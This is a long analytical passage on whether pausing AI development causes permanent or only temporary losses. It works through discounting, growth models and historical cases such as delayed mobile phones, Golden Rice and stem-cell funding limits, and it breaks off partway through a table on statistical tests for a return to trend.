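An analyst who counts welfare directly and sets pure time preference to zero does not discount future benefits. The loss from postponement then depends on whether the benefits ever end. Delaying an entire 20-year stream by a year loses nothing at a rate of zero, since people still get all 20 years. But delaying a constant, endless stream by a year loses a full year's benefits, however low the rate.

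Ord deals with this by assuming that humanity's future is finite, though possibly very long. He draws a curve of the world's value at each moment from now until humanity's end. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. He then considers four simple changes to the curve, each of which has an opposite.

| Change | What it does to the curve | Opposite | Value of the change if humanity's end date is fixed |
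|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Moves it earlier by a set time | Delay | (Final level − today's level) × years advanced |
| Speed-up | Makes everything happen faster by a set percentage | Slow-down | (Final level − average level) × years saved by the end |
| Gain | Raises it by a set amount | Loss | Amount × humanity's remaining years |
| Enhancement | Raises it by a set proportion | Diminution | Proportion × average level × humanity's remaining years |

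Ord uses "slow-down" more narrowly than people do when they talk about slowing AI. In a 1% speed-up, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A slow-down is the reverse, so the world falls further behind the longer the slow-down lasts. Ord calls a pause that postpones everything by a year a "delay". Giving up AI for good could be a slow-down, if AI would have made all later progress faster. A permanent level loss is a "loss" in his terms if the shortfall is a fixed amount, and a "diminution" if it is a fixed proportion.

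Without discounting, a tiny permanent loss can outweigh a long delay, because the permanent loss grows with the length of the future. If humanity lasts a billion years instead of a million, a permanent shortfall loses a thousand times more value, while a year's delay loses no more unless people reach a higher level of well-being by the end. Over a million years, losing one millionth of all value is equivalent to losing one average year.

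Ord doubts that many changes are permanent, because if one person doesn't make a discovery, somebody else usually makes it later. Farming began independently in at least five places, so he thinks anyone who had started it sooner would only have brought progress forward. He considers the loss of something irreplaceable, or values that become fixed and guide people forever, better candidates for permanent change. A critic who expects a slowdown to leave people worse off for a million years has to explain why nobody would make up the loss in that time.

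### Does humanity's last year move?

A small example shows why the end date matters. Suppose welfare is 10 units this year and rises by 10 a year until it reaches 50, after which humanity ends. A slowdown keeps welfare at 10 for one extra year.

| Year | Original | Delay, fixed end | Delay, moving end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
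| 5 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | – | – | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 110 | 160 |

If the end date is fixed, a delay gives people a second year at 10 instead of one at 50, so they lose 40. If the end date moves back with everything else, they still have the year at 50 and gain an extra year at 10. In that case, the delay makes the future slightly better, as long as life today is worth having.

Ord shows that this holds for a curve of any shape, at least for short delays. In his essay for Forethought, he says that advancing progress, if the end also comes sooner, is like skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

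The end would come at a fixed time if the Sun burned out or an asteroid struck, since neither depends on how advanced people are. That time would move if people ended their own future. The essay for Forethought gives the examples of a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after someone discovers it, resources running out, and a civilisation slowly declining under its own bureaucracy.

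AI could cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, in which case a year's delay would give everyone another year to live. But people who want to slow AI usually hope to make the catastrophe less likely, which would be worth far more than postponing it by a year.

A delay also leaves people exposed to today's dangers for another year. Ord accepts that advancing progress by a year could be worthwhile if it lets people skip a year of risk, even though it brings humanity's end closer. By the same reasoning, a slowdown that postpones humanity's end could still be harmful if nuclear war is likely enough during the extra year.

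### Should pure time preference be zero?

According to Ord, most moral philosophers think well-being should not be discounted merely because it comes later, as did Frank Ramsey and the economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod. They argue that people matter equally whenever they live. At a rate of 1%, saving a life a century from now counts for 37% as much as saving one today, though the person who would die has just as much to lose.

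People are impatient mainly about their own benefits, which weakens the argument that a government should discount future benefits out of respect for people's impatience. Ord cites experiments in which people hardly cared about the timing of benefits to others. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, likewise finds that people's impatience gives little reason to discount benefits to those who aren't born yet. A patient's impatience for a cure is a better reason to hurry, since it concerns the patient's own life.

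A more technical objection comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who worried that without discounting, an endless future would have infinite value and policies would be impossible to compare. Ord avoids this by treating the future as finite. He adds that discounting wouldn't always solve the problem, because value might grow as fast as it is discounted.

It is also reasonable to discount future benefits because humanity might not survive to enjoy them. Ord agrees, but would count that risk separately, since people can change it. If an analysis of slowing AI instead includes a fixed chance of extinction in the discount rate, it can't account for any reduction in that risk from the slowdown.

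Freeman and Groom consider rates of 0% and 0.5% both plausible and keep 0.5%, though they admit there is little good evidence about what society prefers. They recommend that officials stop testing long-term projects at both rates and instead publish the undiscounted benefits for each year, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. This seems sensible for AI too, because a single present value would hide who gains and who has to wait.

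Whether the discount rate is 0.5% or zero can decide whether a delay does any harm. Suppose AI would immediately raise welfare to five times today's level, and people would stay at that level until an end date that moves back a year if AI is delayed by a year. At a rate of zero, a year's delay is a gain, because it adds a year at today's level without shortening the period of higher welfare. At 0.5%, by simple arithmetic, the delay becomes a loss if that period would last more than 45 years, because the year gained at the end is then discounted too heavily to make up for starting late.

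Even at a discount rate of 0.001%, the delay is a loss if the good times would last more than about 22,000 years, and a typical species lasts about a million years. More generally, a delay that also postpones the end of the good times is a loss whenever the discounted value of the future is greater than that of staying at today's level forever. So such a delay does no harm only if the rate is exactly zero, or so low that even the end of a very long future still counts for a lot.

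In his Forethought essay, Ord anticipates an appeal to impatience and finds it troubling. If progress is good only because we neglect the people who live at the end, he writes, we are "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". That is a strong objection to discounting those people's welfare. Someone who expects the end to come at a fixed time can accept this objection, since delay is then a loss even at a discount rate of zero.

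### What if nobody knows how humanity will end?

Nobody knows which kind of end is more likely, and Ord does not try to say in his essay for Forethought. He concludes that however well historians of progress show that it has improved people's lives, they can't establish that more of it sooner would be good without also knowing whether it brings the end closer.

A policymaker can still get somewhere by putting a probability on it. Let p be the chance that the end date is fixed. With no discounting, the expected result is another piece of simple arithmetic:

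Expected loss from a year's delay = p × final level − today's level

If welfare in humanity's last year would be ten times today's, a delay is a loss on average as long as the chance that humanity will end at a fixed date is above 10%. If it would be a hundred times today's, the threshold falls to 1%. Someone who thinks the future would be wonderful if humanity lasted until the Sun burns out should therefore regard delay as a loss on average, even if they think people will probably destroy themselves first.

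This doesn't settle the matter, since both numbers are guesses about the very distant future, and the final level is especially hard to guess. Ord depicts a future in which humanity declines before it ends. If the last year is worse than today, a delay is a gain even if the end date is fixed. It would be odd to decide on a one-year pause in AI training by estimating how happy people will be in humanity's last year.

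Fortunately, a policymaker may not have to. If people later make up the delay, Ord's formula puts the loss at the value of a year at the level they have reached by then, minus the value of a year at today's level. The end of humanity doesn't affect this loss, because the delayed world has caught up by then.

This is the catch-up model, except that catching up takes time. In the five-year example, if people return to the original path in year 4, their yearly welfare is 10, 10, 20, 40 and 50. They lose 20 units, compared with 40 if they stayed a year behind until a fixed end. If they return in year 3, they lose 10.

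## Does a lost year of research leave people poorer for good?

If the delay had interrupted research, an economist might not expect people to return to the original path at all. Discoveries stay useful, so a year without any would leave people with less in every later year. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) gives the example of calculus, which dates from the 17th century and has helped people ever since.

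### A year with every laboratory shut

Jones and Summers study what a country gets for the money it spends on research. In one of their thought experiments, everyone stops research for a year and then resumes with the same projects. This freezes growth for a year. If growth is normally 1.8%, people are about 1.8% poorer in every later year than they would have been.

A year of research therefore buys a permanent rise in income, and Jones and Summers divide the value of that rise by its cost:

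Benefit per dollar of research = (g/r) ÷ (x/y)

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate and x/y is the share of national income spent on research. For the United States, they take growth of 1.8%, research spending of 2.7% of national income and a discount rate of 5%. The gain is then worth 36% of a year's income and the research costs 2.7%, so each dollar of research returns $13.30. The return is $9.50 at a discount rate of 7% and $33.30 at 2%.

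That ratio helps someone who is setting a research budget. Someone weighing a slowdown needs the size of the loss itself, for which Jones and Summers' appendix has a slightly different expression:

Cost of a year without research = g/(r − g), in years of current income

This is the earlier formula for a growth freeze, with the Ramsey rate written as r. The denominator, r − g, is the growth-adjusted discount rate. With Jones and Summers' numbers, it is 3.2%, and people lose 0.56 of a year's income. Research spending also stays a year behind from then on, but this saves them only 0.04 of a year's income.

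In the baseline, research pays off at once and all growth comes from it. Jones and Summers relax these assumptions and several others, one at a time.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| Research pays off after 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Research pays off after 20 years | $4.90 |
| A third of growth comes from extra capital, not ideas | $8.90 |
| Ideas work only in new equipment, whose full cost counts too | $4.00 |
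| Official figures understate growth by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |
| Longer lives count as extra income (cautious version) | $15.80 |
| The G7 countries instead of the United States alone | $17.60 |

In "A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation", Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers find it hard to get the average return on a dollar of innovation spending below $4. Counting health, unmeasured growth or benefits abroad can take it above $20. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, built a similar model to compare research with other causes, but it was less sure of its model and didn't know how much weight to put on the result.

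Some of these adjustments change the ratio more than they change the loss from a slowdown. If ideas work only in new equipment, the return per dollar falls by 70%, but mainly because the same gain requires more spending. A pause would postpone that spending as well as the gain, so on Jones and Summers' figures, the net loss from a lost year falls only from 0.52 to 0.42 of a year's income.

A better reason to doubt the baseline is that some progress needs no research. Jones and Summers mention a Swedish ironworks whose workers became more productive without any formal investment. If half of all growth came from people getting better at their jobs this way, the loss from a year without research would be half as large.

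### A trillion dollars from one slightly better year

The economist Matt Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, applies similar reasoning to a much smaller change. He supposes that American income per person grows by 2.1% for one year instead of 2%, then goes back to 2%. His estimate, from April 2026, has two parts:

1. **Income.** Output per person is about $90,000, so an extra 0.1% is worth $90 a year. The average American has about 25 working years left. For 340 million people, that makes $765 billion.
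2. **Health.** American life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years annually. If the rise is 5% larger for one year, each person gains 1.8 days. Clancy values a year of life at $282,000, the bottom of the American health department's range, which makes $479 billion.

Together these come to about $1.2 trillion. Clancy acknowledges taking shortcuts, such as ignoring discounting and people not yet born. His online calculator accounts for both and also gives $1.2 trillion. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), the calculator follows two paths for 300 years and works out how much cash, paid today, would leave people equally well off without the faster growth.

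By the same arithmetic, a year with no growth would lose twenty times as much, about $25 trillion or 0.8 of a year's American output. The income part alone is half a year's output, close to Jones and Summers' 0.56, although Clancy counts 25 years without discounting, while Jones and Summers count every future year and discount them.

Séb Krier (2026), who works on AI policy, used Clancy's estimate to argue against pausing AI. He said a pause would lose enormous value over time, leave more people in absolute poverty and cause needless deaths by delaying medical advances. He allowed that a pause of some kind might be worth considering in certain circumstances, but thought "the evidentiary bar for delaying technological development should obviously be pretty high".

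Clancy's total includes decades of extra income from progress but no allowance for any harm that faster progress might do. This is reasonable in an estimate of what progress is worth when it goes well, and Clancy has asked whether faster science is good at all in the interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*. But people propose to pause AI because they fear such harm. If Krier counts gains over many decades, he also has to count the damage from a catastrophe over the same decades.

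Clancy also was not writing about AI. In a short explainer for the calculator, *What is progress worth?*, he gives more research spending, wider access to clinical trial data and more housing in innovative cities as examples of useful policies. To use his figure to estimate the losses from a pause, Krier would need to know how much the pause would lower growth.

Both also assume that the gain lasts. Clancy compares the economy to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead. (According to the explainer, his model can also handle a boost that wears off, but the public version doesn't offer that option.) The lead lasts if further progress stays equally hard. If progress gets harder as the economy advances, an economy that is ahead slows down first, and one that is behind partly catches up.

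### Why the gap might close

The flat track corresponds to the growth models that follow the economist Paul Romer. In these, a given number of researchers raises productivity by the same percentage every year, however much people have already discovered. If growth was 1% a year before a one-year pause, it returns to 1% afterwards, and productivity stays permanently 1% below its original path.

The steeper track corresponds to "semi-endogenous" models, in which growth still comes from research, but ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers can't keep it going. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a recent model of this kind, in which long-run growth depends on population growth to supply more and more researchers.

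A simple version has one equation:

Growth in productivity = a × S × A^(−B)

S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of productivity, and a is a constant. B measures how fast research gets harder and is unrelated to the B(t) used for benefits in an earlier formula. If B is 0, the level of productivity doesn't affect growth and the equation is Romer's. If B is 3, a country with 1% higher productivity needs about 3% more research to grow at the same rate.

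The fading of the gap follows in four steps:

1. Before the pause, productivity grows at a steady rate g. Research gets harder by B × g a year, so research effort must grow by B × g a year to keep up.
2. Research stops for a year. Productivity ends up lower than it would have been by a proportion g.
3. Researchers return in the numbers they would have had anyway, but the ideas in front of them are easier than the ones they would have been working on. If the gap is z, growth is faster than g by about B × g × z.
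4. The gap therefore closes at a rate of B × g a year.

Suppose that B is 3 and growth is 1%. After the lost year, people are 1% behind. Productivity grows by 1.03% instead of 1% the next year, which closes 3% of the gap. At that rate, half of the gap closes in about 23 years.

The cost of the lost year falls accordingly, because the rate at which the gap fades adds to the discount rate:

Cost of a year without research = g/(r − g + B × g)

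At a growth-adjusted discount rate of 3%, a permanent 1% gap in income costs 0.01/0.03, or 0.33 of a year's income. If the gap starts at 1% and fades by 3% a year, it costs 0.01/0.06, or 0.17 of a year's income. The table also applies this calculation to Jones and Summers' faster growth, treating income and productivity as if they moved together.

Arithmetic: the cost of a year without research, in years of current income

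| B | Half-life of the gap at 1% growth | Cost | Half-life of the gap at 1.8% growth | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Romer) | Never closes | 0.33 | Never closes | 0.56 |
| 1 | 69 years | 0.25 | 39 years | 0.36 |
| 3 | 23 years | 0.17 | 13 years | 0.21 |
| 3.4 | 20 years | 0.16 | 11 years | 0.19 |

When B is 1, people who are, say, $900 a year short stay $900 a year short forever, but that is a shrinking share of their growing income. This is the fixed permanent loss L/r from the earlier formulas. When B is above 1, the shortfall shrinks in dollars too.

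A positive B also limits the loss, because the gap fades. The total cost is then at most 1/B of a year's income, or a third of a year's income if B is 3, however low the growth-adjusted discount rate. The cost of a permanent gap grows without limit as that rate approaches zero, so which model is right matters most to someone who discounts very little because they care equally about all future generations.

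The third step assumes that after the pause there are as many researchers as there would have been without it, because the population kept growing and universities kept teaching. Jones and Summers instead assume that the whole schedule of research moves back a year. Under their assumption, the gap never closes, even if B is 3, because ideas are easier to find but less research effort goes into finding them, and the two effects cancel.

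The gap would also persist if a pause made research permanently smaller. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* points out that the share of resources that goes into research affects the level of output in the long run, but not the growth rate. With B at 3, losing a tenth of all researchers for good would eventually leave productivity about 3.5% lower. That is worse than the loss from a year with no research at all, which is 1% or 2% at first and then fades. A short pause could therefore do most of its lasting damage by causing people to leave research for good.

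### Is research getting harder that quickly?

There is fairly strong evidence that a constant number of researchers does not produce constant growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020; a different Jones) compares research effort with its results in the whole American economy, in particular industries and in individual firms. Doubling the density of computer chips on the schedule of Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

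The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates B at 3.4 for the American economy. Research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research brings, fell by about 5% a year between 1930 and 2015, while productivity itself grew by about 1.5% a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a little more than 3. A value of 3 is therefore reasonable, even slightly cautious.

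In this model the gap shrinks at a rate of B × g, which is also the rate at which research productivity falls. Bloom and colleagues estimate that rate at 5.3% a year, so half of a lost year would be recovered in about 13 years, rather than the 23 in the example with 1% growth. The example is slower only because it assumes slower growth than in their data.

Fading at this speed would reduce the income part of Clancy's estimate from $765 billion to about $420 billion. The reduction is modest because he stops counting after 25 years, when much of the gap would remain. Most of the difference between the two kinds of model comes after that.

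The economy-wide figure hides a lot of variation:

| What Bloom and colleagues studied | B |
|---|---|
| American economy | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Corn yields (two measures) | 4.5 and 7.2 |
| Cotton yields (two measures) | −0.9 and 2.5 |
| Listed companies (four measures) | 0.9 to 1.8 |

A gap can close even when B is low. B for chips is almost as low as in Romer's model, but chips improved by 35% a year, so B × g was still about 7%. A lost year of chip research would open a much wider gap than a lost year of research in general, but half of that gap would close in about ten years.

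On one of the cotton measures, research became more productive over time. Research on some cancers also became much more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas new ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later. While they are getting easier, B is negative, and a field that loses a year falls further and further behind where it would have been. This is a serious reason to doubt that the economy-wide B applies to a young technology.

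Not everyone accepts the explanation that ideas are harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that doesn't speed up when the driver presses the pedal harder, and argues that economists have been too quick to blame diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues themselves suggest that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position.

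Whether a pause does permanent harm depends on which explanation is right. If research slows down because people have already found the easy ideas, the remaining ideas will be no harder to find after a pause. If it slows because institutions get worse each year, researchers will return to the same ideas in worse institutions. Research productivity would fall by 5% a year in both cases, but a year of pause would be lost for good only in the second. Past data on the fall in productivity can't distinguish the two, so the half-life of 13 years depends on an explanation that economists find plausible but haven't proved.

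### Slowing one technology

Jones and Summers consider a year in which all research stops. A pause in training AI models would stop only one kind of research, and biologists, chemists and engineers would keep working. If AI would have supplied a quarter of the 1.8% growth, a lost year of AI research would cost about 0.14 of a year's income with a permanent gap, and about 0.05 with B at 3.

Some of the people and money would also move to other research. Jones and Summers estimate that an extra dollar of research in general returns between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how far past discoveries help later ones and how quickly extra researchers start to duplicate each other's work. If AI companies' spending went to other laboratories during a pause, society would lose only the difference between the returns on AI research and on the research that replaced it. Money that went back to shareholders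 would offset much less of the loss.

A delay to a single field may also be less permanent than a delay to everything. Ord notes in an essay for Forethought that if people advanced only some kinds of progress, the lagging fields might hold back the advanced ones. By the same reasoning, other fields ought to help a delayed one along.

Against this, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* likens a pause in AI today to a pause in electricity in 1880. Stopping electricity could have halted progress in most other technologies. The comparison fits better the more other research comes to rely on AI. If the next model is late, a chemist who needs it to choose her experiments loses part of her year's research, but one who only uses models to edit her prose loses little.

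The comparison with a total stop becomes much closer if AI does the research itself. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) studies a semi-endogenous model in which AI makes capital, such as computers, more important in producing ideas. Companies then invest more, scientists become more productive, and growth speeds up. Faster growth brings still more investment, and the economy's growth rate ends up permanently higher. Losing a year once growth has risen would open a wider gap than losing one earlier.

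The gap would also close more slowly. In the earlier example, it closes because the number of human researchers doesn't depend on how productive the economy is. AI researchers run on computers that somebody has to pay for, so a poorer world has fewer of them. Suppose total research effort rises 1% for every 1% rise in productivity. A world that is 1% behind then does 1% less research. When B is 3, this cancels a third of the advantage it gets from having easier ideas to find. At the same 1% growth, the gap fades at 2% a year instead of 3%, so its half-life rises from 23 years to 35, and the lost year costs 0.20 of a year's income instead of 0.17.

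If research effort rose by 3% for every 1% rise in productivity, the two effects would cancel and the gap would never close, as in Romer's model. With any stronger feedback, the delayed world would fall further behind every year. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* rules this out by assuming that returns to research diminish fast enough to keep growth from exploding. People who expect AI to improve itself at an accelerating pace are in effect rejecting that assumption, and they have the best theoretical grounds for thinking that the world would never make up a lost year of research.

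## Did technologies that were held back catch up afterwards?

In growth theory, people make up a lost year of research only if ideas were getting harder to find and enough researchers return. Past delays offer some evidence of how often that happens. Governments, courts and sometimes scientists have held back mobile phones, medicines, a vitamin-enriched rice, stem-cell research, genetic engineering and nuclear power.

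Most studies of these delays count only what people went without until the technology arrived, so they assume the technology later caught up instead of testing whether it did. To test this, a researcher has to follow the technology for years after the delay and compare its progress with how it would have developed without the delay.

### Mobile phones and voicemail

Cellular telephones were ready in the early 1970s, but the first American network opened only in late 1983, in Chicago. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, blames the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which could not decide whether AT&T should have the radio frequencies to itself, share them or be kept out. He puts the delay at seven to ten years. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, counts more than a decade from the first proposals to a working service,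 and mentions legal and competitive pressures as well as regulation. People in Scandinavia and Japan could buy the service before Americans could, with equipment invented at AT&T's laboratories, so the technology was probably not the obstacle.

Hausman estimated the value of what Americans went without by studying the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993. Where the price was 10% higher, about 5% fewer people subscribed, a price elasticity of 0.51. Customers who would keep the phone at a higher price value it at more than they pay, and the difference is their benefit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the total benefit is yearly spending divided by twice the elasticity. Americans spent about $24 billion a year, so the benefit was about $24 billion a year. Hausman treats this as a lower bound and prefers a curved demand line, which gives about $50 billion.

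He then imagines that in 1983 the country already had a ten-year-old network, about as popular as the real one was in 1994.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and half the demand | $16.7 billion |

He puts the loss for the whole delay at close to $100 billion. Hausman reports that an earlier estimate by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley (1991) was about $85 billion for a ten-year delay. Kwerel and Williams, in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, give it as more than $86 billion.

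Two economists commented on Hausman's paper when it came out. Ariel Pakes believed the lower bound but not the method behind the higher figure. With an elasticity below 1, the curved line implies an infinite benefit unless the analyst cuts it off at some price, and nobody has observed how people behave at very high prices. Gregory Rosston, then at the FCC, thought early phones would have cost far more than Hausman assumed, since a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. He also pointed out that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given the frequencies to one company, so without the delay Americans might have had a monopoly instead of two competing networks.

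Hausman writes that the losses "cannot be regained in subsequent periods", which is true of the calls nobody could make in 1978. His assumptions also imply that people were still worse off after 1983. In his hypothetical case, the network already had millions of customers in 1983, while the real one still had to gain them and reached 42 million only at the end of 1996. The gap between the two would have been almost as large in 1984 as in 1983.

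The delay was closer to postponement at first, because customers and coverage began to grow only when the phone service opened. Chips kept getting cheaper in the meantime, so a network that opened in 1983 could grow faster than one that opened in 1973. The gap should have closed once nearly everyone who wanted a phone had one, which would make this a slow catch-up. A total that counts losses only up to opening day therefore leaves out those from the years before the gap closed.

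The size of this loss would also have been hard to foresee. Around the time the service began, AT&T predicted that the service would have about 1 million subscribers in 1999. Anyone relying on that forecast would have badly underestimated the loss from the FCC's indecision.

Voicemail is a better example of a technology that caught up after a delay. In 1981, AT&T asked the FCC for permission to offer it as part of ordinary phone service. The FCC refused, partly because it feared that AT&T would use income from phone bills to subsidise the new service. The court judgment that broke up AT&T then kept its former local companies out of the business until 1988. They launched voicemail in 1990, which Hausman estimates was five to seven years later than they would have without these obstacles.

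Using the same method on data from 18 states, he estimates that voicemail was worth $1.27 billion a year to customers by 1994, and that its absence cost them roughly $1 billion in 1988. Pakes would have liked him to model answering machines too, because people who owned one missed only the advantages of voicemail over a machine. Either way, the lack of voicemail in 1988 probably didn't make the service any worse in 1994.

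### Faster approval of medicines

The same method can also measure what people gain when a delay gets shorter. Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on most new drugs within six to ten months. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) proposes a method for weighing this speed against safety. A working-paper version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), estimates that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that later had to come off the market.

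The years of life saved are converted from economic gains, not counted from patients who lived longer. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) estimates the gain at $18–31 billion and the cost in safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

The second range is weaker because it relies on side effects that patients, doctors and companies chose to report, and most go unreported. Estimates from patient records suggest that one painkiller, Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, caused tens of thousands of deaths from heart attacks. Those deaths could be enough to turn the whole gain into a loss.

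A faster review gives patients the same drug months earlier, so the estimate is consistent with catch-up. The gain is larger if researchers learn from the drug and its successor also arrives sooner, but a study of single drugs would miss that extra gain.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who lack the vitamin can go blind or die of common infections. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost because farmers could not grow the rice from 2002, when breeders had expected it to be ready, to 2012.

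India loses about 2.3 million years of healthy life annually to vitamin A deficiency. Even under pessimistic assumptions about how many people would eat it, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of those years. Wesseler and Zilberman value a healthy year at only $500, convert the benefits into equal yearly amounts that last forever, and discount them at 3%.

Introduced in 2002, the rice would have been worth $2,764 million after costs. Introduced in 2012, it was worth $2,056 million, valued as of 2002. The difference is $707 million, or 26%, which is exactly what the postponement formula gives:

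Loss = V(1 − e^(−rD)) = 2,764 × (1 − e^(−0.02955 × 10)) = 707

The formula uses a discount rate of 2.955%, the continuous equivalent of 3% a year. The health loss is 1.4 million healthy years with discounting and 2.0 million without. Because the stream of benefits is constant and never ends, the catch-up model would give the same totals as the postponement model, so the estimate is not evidence for either model.

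The paper also gives a larger figure, $1.7 billion, which is the smallest cost the Indian government must have attached to approving the rice if its delay was rational. Wesseler and Zilberman infer this figure from the delay and call it a measure of the opposition's economic power. Readers could easily mistake it for the loss caused by the delay, which the paper estimates separately.

Critics objected that the rice was not ready in 2002 and that there are other ways to treat the deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that they took the date from experienced breeders. They add that regulation slowed the breeding too, by pushing breeders to develop one approved version and cross it into local varieties instead of testing many versions at once. They accept that other treatments have reduced the deficiency in places such as the Philippines, but they expected it to last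 longer in India.

Both objections affect the calculation. If the rice could have been ready only in 2007, the delay up to 2012 was five years, and the same formula gives a loss of about $380 million instead of $707 million. If it was ready in 2002 but better diets will end the deficiency in 2030 anyway, the delay still loses $707 million, but that is now about 45% of the rice's total possible benefit. An analyst who blames regulation for a delay therefore has to establish when the technology would have worked, and calling the benefits "only postponed" requires showing that people will still need them later.

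About three quarters of the benefits, by value, come from preventing deaths and permanent eye damage. Later harvests can protect other children but can't restore the sight of a child who went blind in 2005.

### Stem cells: a halt that researchers worked around

Better evidence on recovery comes from research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for this research, but only on 21 existing cell lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. This was an improvement on having no federal funding, but many scientists had hoped for more because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued funding guidelines and invited proposals a year earlier.

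Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, set out to measure what the restriction did to American research. They did this in four steps:

1. They took the most important stem-cell papers from before the decision, as listed in an NIH report of June 2001.
2. They counted how often later papers cited them, as a measure of how much research built on them.
3. They did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists discovered it at about the same time, and the restriction did not affect it.
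4. They compared how citations from the United States and from other countries changed in the two fields after 2001.

The second field shows what would probably have happened to stem-cell research without the restriction. If American science as a whole was losing ground to other countries, or suffered after the attacks of September 2001, both fields should have been affected.

American stem-cell research fell 35–40% short of its expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely. Researchers who worked with colleagues abroad also lost less than others.

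*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, argues that the restriction increased funding because states, companies and charities stepped in, as California did with its institute of regenerative medicine. Furman and colleagues agree that leading researchers found other money. But they estimate that output in the first years was clearly lower than it would have been without the restriction, and later moved back towards that level.

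This looks like catch-up, but the restriction was still in force in 2007, so researchers recovered by getting around it. This case therefore doesn't show how quickly they would have recovered from a halt they could not get around.

The other reservation is that returning to a normal number of papers each year does not replace the missing ones. If American output was 35–40% below the expected level for the two and a half years to the end of 2003, laboratories lost about one year's worth of papers. To make up the loss, they would have had to publish more than expected for a while, or scientists in other countries would have had to make the same discoveries. The second seems quite likely because Israel, Australia and Britain had strong groups in the field, so patients may have lost less than American laboratories did.

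Citations are also an imperfect measure. Furman and colleagues admit that their method would mislead if scientists had avoided citing stem-cell papers so as not to attract funders' attention. More papers also do not necessarily lead to earlier treatments.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

A shorter halt began in July 1974, when a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, scientists agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules, and the NIH issued guidelines in 1976. By 1978, researchers had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

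People often cite the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments as proof that a pause can do little harm, and it is at least consistent with that claim. It covered a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and the scientists who would have done them supported it. Other molecular biology continued in the meantime, so these scientists kept their skills and laboratories and had better tools when they resumed.

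But this episode has no counterpart to RNA interference, a similar field without a moratorium that would show what biologists would otherwise have achieved. A delay of seven months is too short to see in a single field whose progress depends on a handful of discoveries. If the halt pushed the making of insulin from early 1978 to later that year, the historical record would look much the same. The halt also did not end for everyone at once, since the guidelines kept some experiments out of ordinary laboratories for several more years.

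### Testing for a return to trend

When there is no control group, researchers often compare a series, such as a country's output, with its own earlier trend. Suppose output is 5% below trend after a shock. What happens to that gap can be written in one line:

Next year's gap = ρ × this year's gap + new shocks

If ρ is 0.9, a tenth of the remaining gap closes each year, and the series eventually returns to its trend. If ρ is 1, which statisticians call a unit root, the gap never closes by itself. This matches the permanent gap in Romer's growth model, while a ρ below 1 matches the models in which the gap fades.

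The standard way to tell them apart is the Dickey–Fuller test:

1. The researcher takes the logarithm of the series, which turns steady growth into a straight line.
2. A regression then relates each year's growth to the trend and to the level of the year before.
3. If growth tends to be faster after years in which the series was below its trend, the estimated effect of the previous level is negative. Its size is the share of the gap that closes each year.
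4. The test checks whether this estimate is too far below zero to be a coincidence.

A line fitted to data always passes through the middle of them, so even a series that never returns to its trend tends to look a little as if it does. To allow for this, the test requires the estimate to be about 3.5 standard errors below zero when there are 50 years of data, compared with about 2 in most other tests.

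That makes slow recoveries very hard to detect. According to the theory of these tests, even the best ones have a 50% chance of detecting a return to trend only if the data cover about 13.5/r years, where r is the fraction of the gap that closes each year.

| Share of the gap that closes each year | Half-life of the gap | Years of data needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
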